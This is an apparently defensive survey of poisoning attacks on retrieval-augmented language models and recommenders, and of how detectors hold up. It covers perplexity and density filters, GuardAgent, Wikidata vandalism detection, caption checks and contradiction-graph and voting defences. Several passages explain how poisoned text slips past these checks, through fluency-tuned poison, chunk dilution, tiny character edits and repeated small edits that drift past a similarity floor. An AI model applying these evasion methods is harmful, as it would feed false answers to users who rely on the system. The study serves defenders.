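Language models can now write false passages with roughly the fluency of real ones. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack called P2A, which joins the target question to a coherent paragraph presenting a false answer. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, the poisoned texts had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 55.45, compared with 31.71 for clean texts. On MS MARCO, the averages were 65.48 and 44.89. Poisoned texts were less predictable on average, so perplexity is somewhat informative, but the distributions overlapped heavily. A poisoned text of average perplexity would pass the GPT-2 cut-off of 100 used in *CPA-RAG*. The team did not report miss or false-positive rates for any threshold.

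P3A, a stronger version of the attack, changes a few characters in the P2A text to raise its score with the re-ranker. The next table shows how small these changes are. It also shows how many of the five texts passed to the model were poisoned. The researchers inserted five poisoned texts per question, so poisoned texts could fill all five places.

| Question set | Mean character edits | Share of characters changed | Places taken before the edits | Places taken after |
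|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 5.33 | 1.32% | 56% | 84% |
| MS MARCO | 4.70 | 1.23% | 32% | 56% |
| HotpotQA | 1.42 | 0.29% | 82% | 89% |

These distances are between two versions of a poisoned text, not between poisoned and clean text, so they are no evidence that changing five characters can turn an honest passage into a harmful one. They do show that an edit of about 1% can greatly affect ranking when the attacker has full access to the re-ranker. A perplexity test might have caught some of these edits, since odd characters tend to raise perplexity, but Yang, Liang and colleagues ran that test only on the P2A texts.

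Poison can even be more predictable than clean text. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write poison and rewarded it partly for low perplexity. On questions about the Harry Potter books, the perplexity of its texts averaged 13.13, compared with 23.36 for the whole dataset. A filter that flags only high perplexity would miss such texts. Without the fluency reward, the average rose to 64.07 and the attack success rate dropped from 88% to between 72% and 77%, so writing fluently did not make the attack less successful. As with P2A, the study compares perplexities and does not report how a working detector performed.

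A fluent text may still fail a test of word density. The example in Hu and colleagues' paper is 20 words long but has only nine distinct words, because it states the false answer three times. "Slytherin", "Quaffle" and "possession" alone occur seven times, and dividing by the nine distinct words gives a density of 0.78, almost four times FilterRAG's threshold. But Confundo hides its text inside a longer document, which the test system cut into chunks of 128 tokens. In a chunk with 70 distinct words and no other matches, the same seven occurrences give a density of 0.10, so the chunk passes.

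A text can have low perplexity and still be nonsense. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that creates documents by altering embeddings and converting the result back into words. Across six collections, these documents had average perplexities between 159 and 522, compared with about 6,000 to 59,000 for HotFlip, an older method that swaps one token at a time. On Quora, a collection of user questions averaging 11 words, their perplexities overlapped with those of clean texts. The documents were nonsense by design, and a language model judged that at least 94% of them in each collection did not answer the query. The attack inserts new documents, so it is a poor model of a seller's careful edit, but the Quora result suggests that perplexity is especially unreliable for very short texts.

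*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that spreads a false claim over several documents, each of which supports the claim without appearing malicious on its own. Scoring each document separately may miss the pattern, but comparing the documents might expose it.

### GuardAgent

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns passages in search or question-answering systems. In *GuardAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2027) tested detection on edits to item metadata in recommenders where a language model reads the items' titles and descriptions. The study covers provider-side poisoning, in which sellers promote their own items. It was released in November 2026, ahead of a conference in February 2027, and is unrelated to an earlier agent-safety system of the same name.

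GuardAgent is a set of prompts and stored records built around existing language models. It starts with a short list of rules, written by a language model, about signs of manipulation such as exaggerated claims, false urgency and odd spelling. It then improves the rules on labelled examples:

1. GPT-3.5 receives two versions of a title, one original and one manipulated, and uses the current rules to pick the manipulated one and explain the choice.
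2. If the choice is wrong, the system stores the pair and the faulty explanation.
3. After three failures, GPT-5 compares the versions within each pair and looks for patterns across all three. It strengthens rules that missed real signs of manipulation and narrows rules that ordinary marketing language had triggered.
4. The revised rules go into short-term memory, and the labelled examples accumulate in long-term memory.

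To check a new title, the system embeds it and fetches the three most similar labelled examples from long-term memory. GPT-5 then applies the current rules to the title, using those examples as a guide, and returns a yes or no with its reasons. It sees only one version of the title, so the task is harder than the pairwise choice used to refine the rules. In one printed explanation, the features counted against a text included repeated exclamation marks, superlatives and vague claims without checkable specifications.

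The data covered 10,620 musical instruments on Amazon and a sample of 1,318 businesses on Yelp. The researchers ran six published attacks on the titles: two that alter characters, two that replace words, and two that add promotional words or rewrite the whole title. They kept only the edits that got the item recommended to more users. They used 70% of the examples to refine the rules and the other 30% for testing.

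GuardAgent was compared with six alternatives. Four were simpler ways of prompting the same language models: with no help, with random labelled examples, with similar labelled examples, or with the initial rules left unchanged. The other two were a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier and a perplexity detector. The perplexity detector used the open model Qwen3-8B and a threshold set to keep false positives below 1% on clean titles.

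| Detector | Amazon: miss rate | Amazon: false-positive rate | Yelp: miss rate | Yelp: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no help | 68% | 2% | 83% | 0% |
| With random examples | 31% | 5% | 46% | 2% |
| With similar examples | 21% | 5% | 35% | 4% |
| With fixed rules | 25% | 8% | 52% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 40% | 8% | 36% | 4% |
| Perplexity | 98% | 1% | 99% | 1% |
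| GuardAgent | 12% | 3% | 32% | 1% |

Perplexity detected almost none of the attacks, although it should work best on short titles. Two changed words in a 17-word title are 12% of the text, so averaging dilutes them much less than in a long description. It probably failed because legitimate titles are also strings of brand names, sizes and accessories, which a language model predicts poorly. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging these titles also misses the attacks, including those that insert visible typing errors.

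GuardAgent did much better, and both kinds of memory contributed. Without the revised rules, its miss rate on Amazon rose from 12% to 21%, and without the stored examples it rose to 19%. Removing the step where it learns from failures in batches had a larger effect, raising the miss rate to 33% on Amazon and from 32% to 51% on Yelp.

GuardAgent did well against altered characters and added promotional language. It did worst against replaced words, the edits closest to a small, careful rewrite, particularly on Yelp, where business names vary more than product titles. The printed examples of word replacement are clumsy, such as one that turns "Full Size Beginner Electric Guitar" into "Full Waist Beginning Electric Guitar", which few shoppers would accept. Natural synonyms would be harder to detect, so the reported miss rates may be too low for a seller who chose them.

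The test data contained equal numbers of manipulated and clean titles, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. In the marketplace imagined earlier, with 100 poisoned edits among 10,000, the Amazon rates would produce 88 correct alarms and 297 false ones. About 23% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 97% in the balanced test. The Yelp rates would produce 68 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Yang, Xu and colleagues recommend human review for decisions with serious consequences.

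They do not report how many titles the test contained, so it is hard to judge how reliable the lead over the second-best method is. They also do not state whether different manipulated versions of the same title could appear on both sides of the split. If they could, a detector that looks up similar labelled examples would have an easier task than it would with a new product.

The researchers also tested GuardAgent on DrunkAgent, an attack absent from the training examples. DrunkAgent manipulates item descriptions to mislead recommenders that remember past interactions. GuardAgent caught every case with almost no false positives. But the DrunkAgent text printed in the paper contains direct commands to the model and long runs of exclamation marks, which closely match GuardAgent's rules, so this result is weak evidence that it would catch subtler edits. No attacker in the study knew GuardAgent's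 rules or rewrote a title until it passed, so the results do not cover adaptive attacks. A seller could run such an attack without seeing the rules, by submitting variants until the platform accepts one.

GuardAgent also evaluates each new title without the version it replaces, although it is trained on pairs of original and manipulated titles. The earlier version would be useful evidence, and a marketplace that keeps its old records would already have it.

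## Comparing a text with its earlier version and with the item it describes

A marketplace that keeps old listings can judge an edit by what it changed. It can also compare the new text with a photo of the item or a field in the product catalogue. Comparing versions reveals every change but doesn't show which version is true. A photo or catalogue field can expose a false claim, even one that was there from the start, but only if it covers what the claim describes.

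### Measuring a change

A word-level diff lists the words that an editor inserted, deleted or replaced. For example, a seller's description might read, "Waterproof leather boots with a 2-year warranty. Each boot weighs 600 g." If the seller changes "2-year" to "5-year", the diff has one entry. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one version into the other. Here it is 1, or 8% of the description's 12 words.

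Neither measure shows how much a change matters. Swapping the two sentences gives buyers no new information, but it has an edit distance of ten because five words must be deleted from the end and inserted at the start. A limit on edit size would flag the swap and let the false warranty through. Embedding similarity usually works better for a swap, but it can miss a changed number, as it did with the tax deduction that Patil altered.

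A more useful check compares the claims in the two versions. A program extracts each claim as an item, a property and a value, then matches the claims by property. For the boots, it would report that the warranty went from 2 years to 5. The marketplace could let sellers change prices freely but ask for evidence when a warranty gets longer. This works poorly for words such as "exhilarating", which contain no value to compare. A changed value may also be a correction. A content hash takes less computation, but it shows only that something changed. Nazary and colleagues recommend consistency checks on item text but did not build any.

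### Why a similarity floor is weak

The following calculation shows how far an edit that respects the similarity floor can still move a score. Let q, d and d′ be the embeddings of the query, the old text and the new text, each scaled to length 1, and let s be the similarity of the two texts, d · d′. The change in the query's score is q · d′ − q · d, which equals q · (d′ − d). A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, and q has length 1, so

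|q · d′ − q · d| ≤ ‖d′ − d‖ = √(2 − 2s).

The last step holds because the squared length of d′ − d is 1 + 1 − 2s. With a similarity floor of 0.80, the score can change by up to √0.4, or about 0.63. Patil measured a similarity of 0.9964 in a test of in-place edits, and even at that level the score can change by up to 0.085.

These are upper bounds, and an edit to an already relevant text cannot reach them. A rise of 0.63 requires a query that scored −0.32 against the old text and scores 0.32 against the new one. If the old score c is known and lies below s, a tighter limit on the new score is

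c · s + √(1 − c²) · √(1 − s²).

The table applies both limits, using an old score of 0.60 for the second.

| Similarity of old and new text | Largest change in any query's score | Highest new score if the old one was 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 0.9964 | 0.085 | 0.67 |
| 0.9998 | 0.02 | 0.62 |

How many places a text gains from such a rise depends on the gaps between neighbouring results' scores, which vary with the model and the collection. Nazary and colleagues report ranks but no scores, so the gaps in their results are unknown. Suppose, for example, that 50 rivals have evenly spaced scores from 0.70 down to 0.50, about 0.004 apart. A text that starts at 0.60 could in principle overtake every rival above it with an edit that keeps its similarity to the earlier version at 0.99. With a similarity of 0.9964 it could pass 16 rivals,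 and with 0.9998 it could pass four.

Real edits will usually gain less, because the attacker must find readable words that move the embedding towards the query. Even so, the synonym swaps by Song and colleagues often lifted passages into the top three at an average similarity above 99%.

The bound also requires the check and the search to use the same embedding model. Nazary and colleagues defined their floor with Sentence-BERT, but one of their retrievers was an OpenAI model. A floor measured with one model does not strictly limit scores from another, and it does not limit the effect on a re-ranker or on the language model's answer.

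Repeated edits could also evade the check. A similarity threshold of 0.99 allows an edit to turn the embedding by about 8 degrees, so ten edits could turn it by 81 degrees if each were compared only with the previous version. Comparing each edit with the last version that a person approved would prevent this drift.

### Evidence from Wikidata

The largest body of evidence on judging edits comes from vandalism detection. Wikidata is a public database of facts that anyone can edit. Each item has a head, with names and short descriptions in many languages, and a body of structured statements. Every edit is stored as a revision, so a detector can examine real changes to existing records.

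A single changed value can reach many people. In 2017, a vandal altered Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria, and iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem got the answer "Despacito", a pop song (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025, *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*).

Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2016), in *Vandalism Detection in Wikidata*, studied 24 million manual edits. They counted an edit as vandalism if a trusted user had undone it with a tool meant for that purpose, which gave 103,205 cases. A manual check found that 86% of these really were vandalism, as were about 1% of the other edits.

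Their detector used 47 features. The 27 content features included capital letters, offensive words, and how often a property or value occurred elsewhere in Wikidata. The 20 context features covered the editor, the item's history and the type of edit. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, turned all 47 features into a score. The next table gives the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged edits that are bad, and recall is the share of bad edits that the detector flags.

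| Features and method | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Content only, default settings | 0.735 | 0.141 |
| Context only, default settings | 0.870 | 0.289 |
| Both, default settings | 0.894 | 0.342 |
| Both, tuned, with edits grouped into sessions | 0.991 | 0.491 |

Much of the classifier's performance came from information about the editor. The number of edits a user had made gave an AUROC of 0.952 by itself, higher than all 47 features together gave with default settings. However, its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.043. About 12% of edits by unregistered users were vandalism, compared with 0.07% of edits by registered users. Content features mainly improved precision, and context features mainly improved recall.

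The large gain in the last row came partly from grouping a user's consecutive edits to an item into a session, since one act of vandalism makes the edits around it more suspect. The drawback is that the detector must wait for the session to end.

Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli (2017), in *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata*, also relied heavily on the editor's characteristics. Their classifier caught 89% of vandalism while reducing reviewers' workload by 98%. However, they split their data at random, so edits from one session could end up in both the training and test data.

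### High AUROC, low precision

Despite its AUROC of 0.991, the system in the 2016 study can raise far more false alarms than correct ones, because only about 0.2% of the test edits were vandalism. One threshold caught 98.8% of the vandalism but wrongly flagged 9% of the other edits. In 100,000 edits, that means 198 correct alarms and 8,982 false ones, a precision of 2%, which Heindorf and colleagues report in their conference slides. This is still ten times better than reviewing edits at random, and it leaves reviewers with a tenth as many edits to check. The team estimated that the system could catch up to 30% of vandalism if it undid edits without human review.

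In a later competition, AUROC was a poor guide to precision. Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2017), in *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017*, tested five teams' detectors and several older ones on 10.4 million new edits. The table compares the winner, Buffaloberry, with another entry and the 2016 detector, retrained on newer data. Precision and recall are for a threshold of 0.5.

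| Detector | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffaloberry | 0.947 | 0.458 | 68% | 26% |
| 2016 detector | 0.932 | 0.486 | 78% | 15% |
| Honeyberry | 0.928 | 0.206 | 0.4% | 85% |

Honeyberry and the 2016 detector had almost the same AUROC, but at this threshold only one in 250 of Honeyberry's alarms was correct, compared with nearly four in five of the 2016 detector's. A different threshold would narrow the gap but not close it. The teams competed on AUROC and had little reason to tune for precision, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on any one threshold, also differs by more than a factor of two.

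All the detectors did much worse on edits by registered users. For Buffaloberry, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.613 on edits by unregistered users to 0.053 on edits by registered ones. Part of this drop occurred because vandalism by registered users is rare, but the AUROC, which does not depend on rarity, also fell, from 0.938 to 0.820. Spot checks suggested that registered users' vandalism was more sophisticated, and some of the edits were probably honest mistakes.

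One case from the competition resembles an attack through a trusted account. On June 19, 2016, a highly reputable user made 1,287 slightly incorrect edits with an automatic tool. These were 12% of the edits that counted as vandalism in the two-month test. Leaving them out raised Buffaloberry's AUROC from 0.947 to 0.988, so the detector had ranked many of them as safe. A daily limit on how many records one account may change would have at least triggered a review.

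False facts were also harder to find than defaced text. In the 2016 study, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.575 for item heads and 0.216 for item bodies, where vandals often enter wrong values that look plausible. Vandalism was rarer in the bodies, which explains part of the gap.

### Newer Wikimedia models

Trokhymovych and colleagues built a newer model, Graph2Text, that makes more use of what an edit changed:

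1. A program compares each revision with the one before it and lists what the editor inserted, removed or changed.
2. It converts structured statements into text by replacing Wikidata's numeric codes with English names.
3. A language model trained on about 100 languages scores each change.
4. A second model combines the average of these scores with information about the edit and the editor.

Graph2Text had an AUROC of 0.924 on 645,264 edits from the last three months of the data. A version that used only the content of the change did about as well as one that used only information about the edit and the editor. This is the most encouraging result here for version comparison, because earlier content-only detectors had done much worse. The content-only version was also fairer to newcomers, flagging edits by anonymous users 2.1 times as often as edits by registered ones, compared with 4.4 times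 for the full model and 5.7 times for ORES, the older system Graph2Text was meant to replace.

The test data make precision look better than it would be in practice. The researchers kept all reverted edits but only a sample of the others, and after further filtering, reverted edits made up 6.2% of the test set. To catch 90% of them, reviewers had to look at 9% of all edits in the set, so about 62% of the flagged edits had been reverted. If only 0.2% of edits were bad, as in the 2016 study's test, precision would fall to about 5% at the same error rates.

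*Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*, a page on Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, documents the model's launch for Wikidata in November 2025. The first test version scored an AUROC of 0.899 on edits labelled by an expert, below the expected 0.934. The most serious errors came from the step that replaces codes with names. One edit's estimated risk rose from 0.05 to 0.44. After engineers fixed the code, the AUROC returned to 0.934. They later calculated that scoring about 42 edits a second, each in around half a second, would take 56 processor cores. Phabricator also describes separate prediction streams for Wikimedia's other revert-risk models.

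These results apply only partly to sellers. A seller is a registered user with a history, usually edits their own listings, and may know how to write text that avoids detection. The strongest signals of vandalism, such as anonymity and a lack of earlier edits, would often be missing. Reverted edits are also a poor stand-in for poisoning, because reviewers revert only what they notice, so a small edit that successfully poisons a listing may never be labelled as poisoning in a detector's training data.

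### Comparing a caption with its picture

When a record contains a picture, the defender can compare the caption with the picture, which the caption writer may not control. The usual check embeds both with a model trained on pictures and text, then flags pairs with low cosine similarity. *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) tested this check against MM-MEPA, an attack that changes only the text attached to images.

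The target is a RAG system that answers questions from pictures and captions. Its search score is a weighted sum of how well the query matches the picture and how well it matches the caption, so a better caption match can raise an entry's rank even if the picture stays the same. For each attack, the researchers had a language model write several captions containing a false answer. They dropped those that matched the picture too poorly, so that the attack would pass the image-caption check, and kept the remaining caption closest to the query.

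The researchers used 230 questions from MultimodalQA and 2,511 from WebQA, two public question sets, and added one poisoned caption per question. The system passed one entry to the answering model for MultimodalQA and two for WebQA. The following results are for four retrievers with BLIP-2 as the answering model. "Clean recall" is the share of questions for which the retriever found a correct picture without an attack.

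| Question set and retriever | Clean recall | Poisoned caption retrieved | Attack success | Attack success, question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, CLIP | 96.5% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 48.5% |
| MultimodalQA, FLAVA | 69.1% | 38.3% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| MultimodalQA, OpenCLIP | 97.8% | 43.5% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| MultimodalQA, SigLIP | 15.2% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 87.1% |
| WebQA, CLIP | 66.1% | 89.1% | 64.5% | 60.3% |
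| WebQA, FLAVA | 68.4% | 89.1% | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| WebQA, OpenCLIP | 78.5% | 94.1% | 66.7% | 62.9% |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 15.7% | 11.4% | 25.4% | 21.1% |

With LLaVA, the other answering model, the attack succeeded less often, in 24% to 73% of cases with the original questions.

The headline attack success rate of 91.6% was measured with SigLIP, which found the right picture for only 15% of the MultimodalQA questions even without an attack. A caption written for the question can easily outrank other entries in such a system. With the three retrievers that worked reasonably well on the same questions, the attack succeeded 48% to 53% of the time.

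In five of the eight rows, attack success is higher than the share of questions for which the system retrieved the poisoned caption. Edemacu and Shokri counted a success whenever the final answer appeared word for word in that caption, so a short answer could match by chance. Different totals explain part of the excess on MultimodalQA, because the success rates there fit a total of 202 questions, not the 230 used for retrieval. They cannot explain all of it, because with CLIP the 50.0% success rate is 101 of 202 questions, while the 40.4% retrieval rate is 93 of 230. Edemacu and Shokri do not report how often chance matches occur without poison.

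The loss of correct answers is better evidence of harm. With CLIP and BLIP-2, accuracy fell from 45% to 31% on MultimodalQA and from 36% to 6% on WebQA.

The image-caption check did little to separate clean captions from poisoned ones, and their similarity scores largely overlapped for all four retrievers and both question sets. The scores overlap because a poisoned caption can still fit the picture as a whole. In one printed example, the question is what style of earrings the singer P. Susheela is wearing, and the poisoned caption has the right person and the right kind of object but falsely describes the earrings as studs. The suggested detection threshold of 0.2 is also very loose, since it allows an angle of about 78 degrees between picture and caption, compared with 37 degrees for a floor of 0.80 between two versions of a text.

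Edemacu and Shokri plot the overlap but give no miss rate or false-positive rate. They added whole new captions and left the clean ones in place. If an attacker instead replaced an existing caption with one of these, comparing it with the old version might easily reveal the change. An edit that changed only the style of the earrings would be harder to notice, and the image-caption check would probably miss it too, because even less of the caption would change.

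The second defence rewords the user's question before the search, in case the attack depends on the exact wording. This had little effect. In the worst case, SigLIP on MultimodalQA, attack success fell from 0.916 to 0.871. Across all retrievers and both answering models, the change ranged from a fall of 4.5 percentage points to a rise of 0.5. With CLIP and BLIP-2 on MultimodalQA, rewording also reduced accuracy under attack from 31% to 27%. The attack still works because it matches the meaning of the question, which a good rewording preserves.

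### Stronger checks

Edemacu and Shokri suggest matching text to regions of the image but did not test this. A system would split the caption into claims, find the part of the picture relevant to each one, and check whether that part supports it. For the singer, it would examine her ears instead of comparing the caption with the whole photo. This addresses the cause of the overlap, but it cannot check claims about things a photo doesn't show, such as a warranty or a release date.

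Their other untested suggestion is to run several retrievers and filter out entries on which they disagree. An edit tuned to one embedding model may not work on another. The poisoned captions did much better with SigLIP than with the other three retrievers on MultimodalQA, and much worse on WebQA. But SigLIP also disagreed with the others when there was no attack. CLIP found the right picture for 96.5% of the MultimodalQA questions and SigLIP for 15.2%, so the two must have differed on at least 81% of them. A filter based on this pair would discard a lot of good evidence. CLIP and OpenCLIP are closer in accuracy, but they retrieved poison at similar rates, and the same captions may have worked on both.

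Comparing text with structured fields is better suited to numbers. A program could extract "600 g" from a description and compare it with the weight in the catalogue. None of these studies tested such a check on poisoned descriptions, but two related ideas have been tested. In the 2016 study, Heindorf and colleagues tried features that measured how unusual a value was for its property, such as an unexpected gender. These features did not improve the detector, which they attributed to the sparse links between Wikidata's items at the time. They also describe an earlier method that used search engines to check the facts in Wikipedia edits. This method outperformed previous detectors, but only on a small dataset, and it seemed too slow for hundreds of millions of edits.

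A structured field is useful as evidence only if the author of the text cannot also change the field. Many sellers fill in both the description and the weight field, so a dishonest one can enter the same false weight in both. A weight measured in the marketplace's own warehouse would be much harder to fake.

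## Comparing retrieved documents with one another

Most claims can't be checked directly, but a RAG system can often compare them with other evidence, because a search usually returns several documents on the same subject. If four documents agree and one differs, the one that differs may be wrong. Defences based on this idea compare the answers that the documents support, how similar the documents are, or how much each one influences the language model. Most of these defences work only if unaltered documents cover the same fact and outnumber the altered ones.

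### Contradiction graphs

Suppose someone asks how much weight a bicycle rack can carry, and the search returns five pages. Four give the correct limit of 15 kg, but the seller behind the second-ranked page has changed it to 45 kg. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, describe a defence that would treat these pages as follows:

1. The language model answers the question from each page separately. It answers "45 kg" from page 2 and "15 kg" from the others.
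2. A natural-language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one statement supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another, compares every pair of answers. Five answers make ten pairs.
3. The system draws a graph with a point for each page and a line between any two pages whose answers contradict each other. Page 2 gets a line to each of the other four.
4. The system finds the largest group of pages with no lines between them, here pages 1, 3, 4 and 5. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages.
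5. The language model answers the question again, using only that group.

Finding the largest group becomes very slow for big collections, but for 20 documents there are only about a million groups to check, which takes milliseconds.

The result depends on how many pages the seller alters and how many the search returns:

| Pages returned | Pages with 15 kg | Pages with 45 kg | Pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
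| Five, one altered | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| Five, two altered | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 |
| Three, two altered | 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Two, one altered | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two, with the altered page first | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A second altered copy displaces the correct limit when there are three pages, but not when there are five. In the last two rows the groups are the same size, so rank decides between them. An edit that also moves the page to first place would win that tie.

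The altered page can also survive if the NLI model makes mistakes. In the first row, the model would have to miss at least three of the four contradictions, including the one with page 1. If it missed each contradiction independently 20% of the time, this would happen for about 2% of questions. A 40% miss rate would raise that to about 14%. Shen and colleagues simulated the same two error rates with more documents and found that malicious documents almost never entered the chosen group until they made up about three of ten documents, or seven of 20.

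The researchers also proved two guarantees. If the NLI model is perfect and fewer than half of the documents are malicious, the method keeps exactly the clean ones. If the NLI model makes errors, but its error rates are low enough and at most a fifth of the documents are malicious, the chance of keeping a malicious one shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. For 15 documents with three malicious ones, one version of the conditions allows false contradictions in fewer than about 2% of clean pairs and missed contradictions in fewer than about 25% of pairs with one clean and one malicious document.

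The second proof assumes that the NLI model's errors are independent, which seems optimistic. Clean answers resemble one another, so wording that makes the model miss a contradiction with one of them will probably make it miss contradictions with the rest. Shen and colleagues tried such wording by having the malicious document produce the answer "A or B", where A is correct and B is false. The document entered the final selection more often, but accuracy did not fall, because the language model usually answered A.

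For larger searches, ReliabilityRAG makes 20 random draws of two documents each, favouring higher-ranked documents. It generates an answer from each pair and builds the graph from those answers. Shen and colleagues calculate that if malicious documents hold 10% of the total weight in the draw, the result should be free of them at least 97.9% of the time. With their settings, the top document of 50 has almost exactly 10% of the weight. Yet when they poisoned that document, the final selection included it for 61% of questions.

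The likely reason is that most of the retrieved documents did not answer the question. The system discards answers of "I don't know", so the poisoned document accounts for a larger share of the remaining answers. Only 19% to 31% of the documents, depending on the question set, contained the correct answer word for word. Ten search results may therefore supply only two or three votes for the correct answer, and two altered copies could match them.

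### Voting on separate answers

An earlier defence, RobustRAG, also has the language model answer from separate documents or small groups of documents, but combines the answers without a graph. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, which introduced RobustRAG, calls this strategy "isolate-then-aggregate". *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) describes RobustRAG's keyword version, which extracts keywords from each answer and keeps those that occur in more answers than the number of passages it assumes are corrupted. The language model then writes the final answer from those keywords.

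In the rack example, suppose the system assumes that at most one page is corrupted, so it keeps only numbers that occur in at least two answers. "15 kg" occurs in four answers and "45 kg" in one, so the system keeps only the correct limit. If the seller alters a second page, the counts become three and two, and the system keeps both numbers. Raising the assumed maximum to two removes "45 kg" again, but it would also remove any correct answer that only two pages support. A contradiction graph doesn't need an assumed maximum.

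*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) also provides a certificate, a lower bound on the quality of the answers. The bound holds for up to a stated number of corrupted passages, whatever they contain, because each can affect only the answer from its own group. The certificate does not guarantee that the search results will stay within that limit, and it can't supply a correct answer that the clean passages lack.

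Answering from each document separately fails when the answer depends on several documents. Choudhary and colleagues report that on HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from two or more passages, the separate answers were always "I don't know".

Shen and colleagues compared the two defences by replacing one of ten retrieved passages with a false one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4o-mini on 100 news questions from RealtimeQA and 500 questions from Natural Questions. "First" and "last" refer to the rank of the false passage.

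| Defence | RealtimeQA, no attack | RealtimeQA, first | RealtimeQA, last | Natural Questions, no attack | Natural Questions, first | Natural Questions, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 45 | 55 | 66.6 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 67 | 68 | 60.4 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 66.0 | 64.2 | 65.8 |

ReliabilityRAG did better than RobustRAG in every column and lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point when there was no attack. On Natural Questions, RobustRAG did slightly worse under attack than no defence, because it lost more correct answers than it protected.

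The false passages were crude, with the same fabricated text repeated ten times. Both defences compare answers rather than wording, so they should also catch a single altered number if enough genuine documents give the right one, but the experiments did not test this. ReliabilityRAG raised the median time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, mainly because the model has to answer from every passage separately.

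### Groups of similar passages

Other defences look for poisoned passages that resemble one another. When an attacker uses one method to generate several passages that give the same false answer to a question, the passages tend to have similar embeddings. *TrustRAG* (2025) groups the retrieved passages with K-means clustering. The algorithm starts with two centres and assigns each passage to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. TrustRAG treats an unusually tight group as suspicious.

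*SeCon-RAG* (2025) also uses K-means but applies it to the document collection, removing texts too close to the centre of their cluster. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) introduces RAGDefender, which filters retrieved passages with lightweight machine learning. The paper reports that RAGDefender outperformed earlier defences across several attacks and proportions of poisoned text.

A seller who edits only one page leaves no group of poisoned documents to find. The best evidence on this point comes from *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested TrustRAG with different numbers of poisoned documents. The table shows the attack success rate with one and two poisoned documents per question, for 100 questions from each set.

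| Language model | Natural Questions, one | Natural Questions, two | MS MARCO, one | MS MARCO, two | HotpotQA, one | HotpotQA, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 40% | 2% | 44% | 7% | 54% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 4% | 6% | 7% | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 3% | 24% | 4% | 46% | 10% |

With Mistral-Nemo and GPT-4o, a single poisoned document did far more damage than two, which fits a defence that depends on finding similar texts. Llama 3.1 does not show the pattern, and Wei and colleagues don't explain why. Their figures also need some caution because RobustRAG's results on HotpotQA with one and two poisoned documents are identical for Mistral-Nemo and GPT-4o, in both accuracy and attack success, which may be a copying error.

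A later stage of TrustRAG compares the passages with the language model's own knowledge. This may explain why TrustRAG still helped against the single poisoned passages in Dahal and Xiong's test.

Accurate product pages can also be nearly identical, since shops often copy the manufacturer's description. If all five rack pages use the same text, the altered one differs by a single digit and falls into the same tight group as the others. A clustering filter would not single it out and might discard the accurate pages with it. TrustRAG also measures how much wording the passages in a group share, which helps it avoid discarding clean passages along with a poisoned one, but this measure cannot identify the false page when the descriptions are copied.

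### Influence on the answer

Choudhary and colleagues instead compare passages using the language model's attention weights. The model computes these weights as it writes each token, and they determine how much it draws on each earlier token. For each passage, they add up the attention from the answer to the passage's tokens and divide by the total for all passages. If ten passages receive equal attention, each scores 10%.

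Their filter uses variance, the average squared distance from the mean, to measure how uneven these scores are. If the variance exceeds 26.2, a threshold estimated from clean results, the filter removes the passage with the highest score and computes the scores again. It stops when the variance falls below the threshold or when it has removed the assumed maximum number of corrupted passages. If nine of ten passages have the same score, the tenth triggers the filter when its score reaches about 25%.

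This approach seems well suited to small edits, because one altered number can attract a lot of attention. If the model answers "45 kg" for the rack, it probably drew heavily on the altered number, whereas an answer of "15 kg" means the altered page did no harm. Two altered copies are harder to detect because they can share the attention. For example, if one of ten passages gets 36% of the attention and the others share the rest equally, the variance is 75. If two passages split that 36% equally, the variance is only 16 and the filter does nothing.

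To define how well an attack hides, Choudhary and colleagues describe a game:

1. A referee picks a question and retrieves a clean set of passages.
2. The attacker adds poisoned passages, up to a fixed share ε (epsilon) of the retrieved set, and the referee retrieves again.
3. The defender receives the clean and corrupted sets in random order and has to pick the corrupted one.

Guessing at random wins half the time, so the defender's advantage is

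|P(defender wins) − 1/2|.

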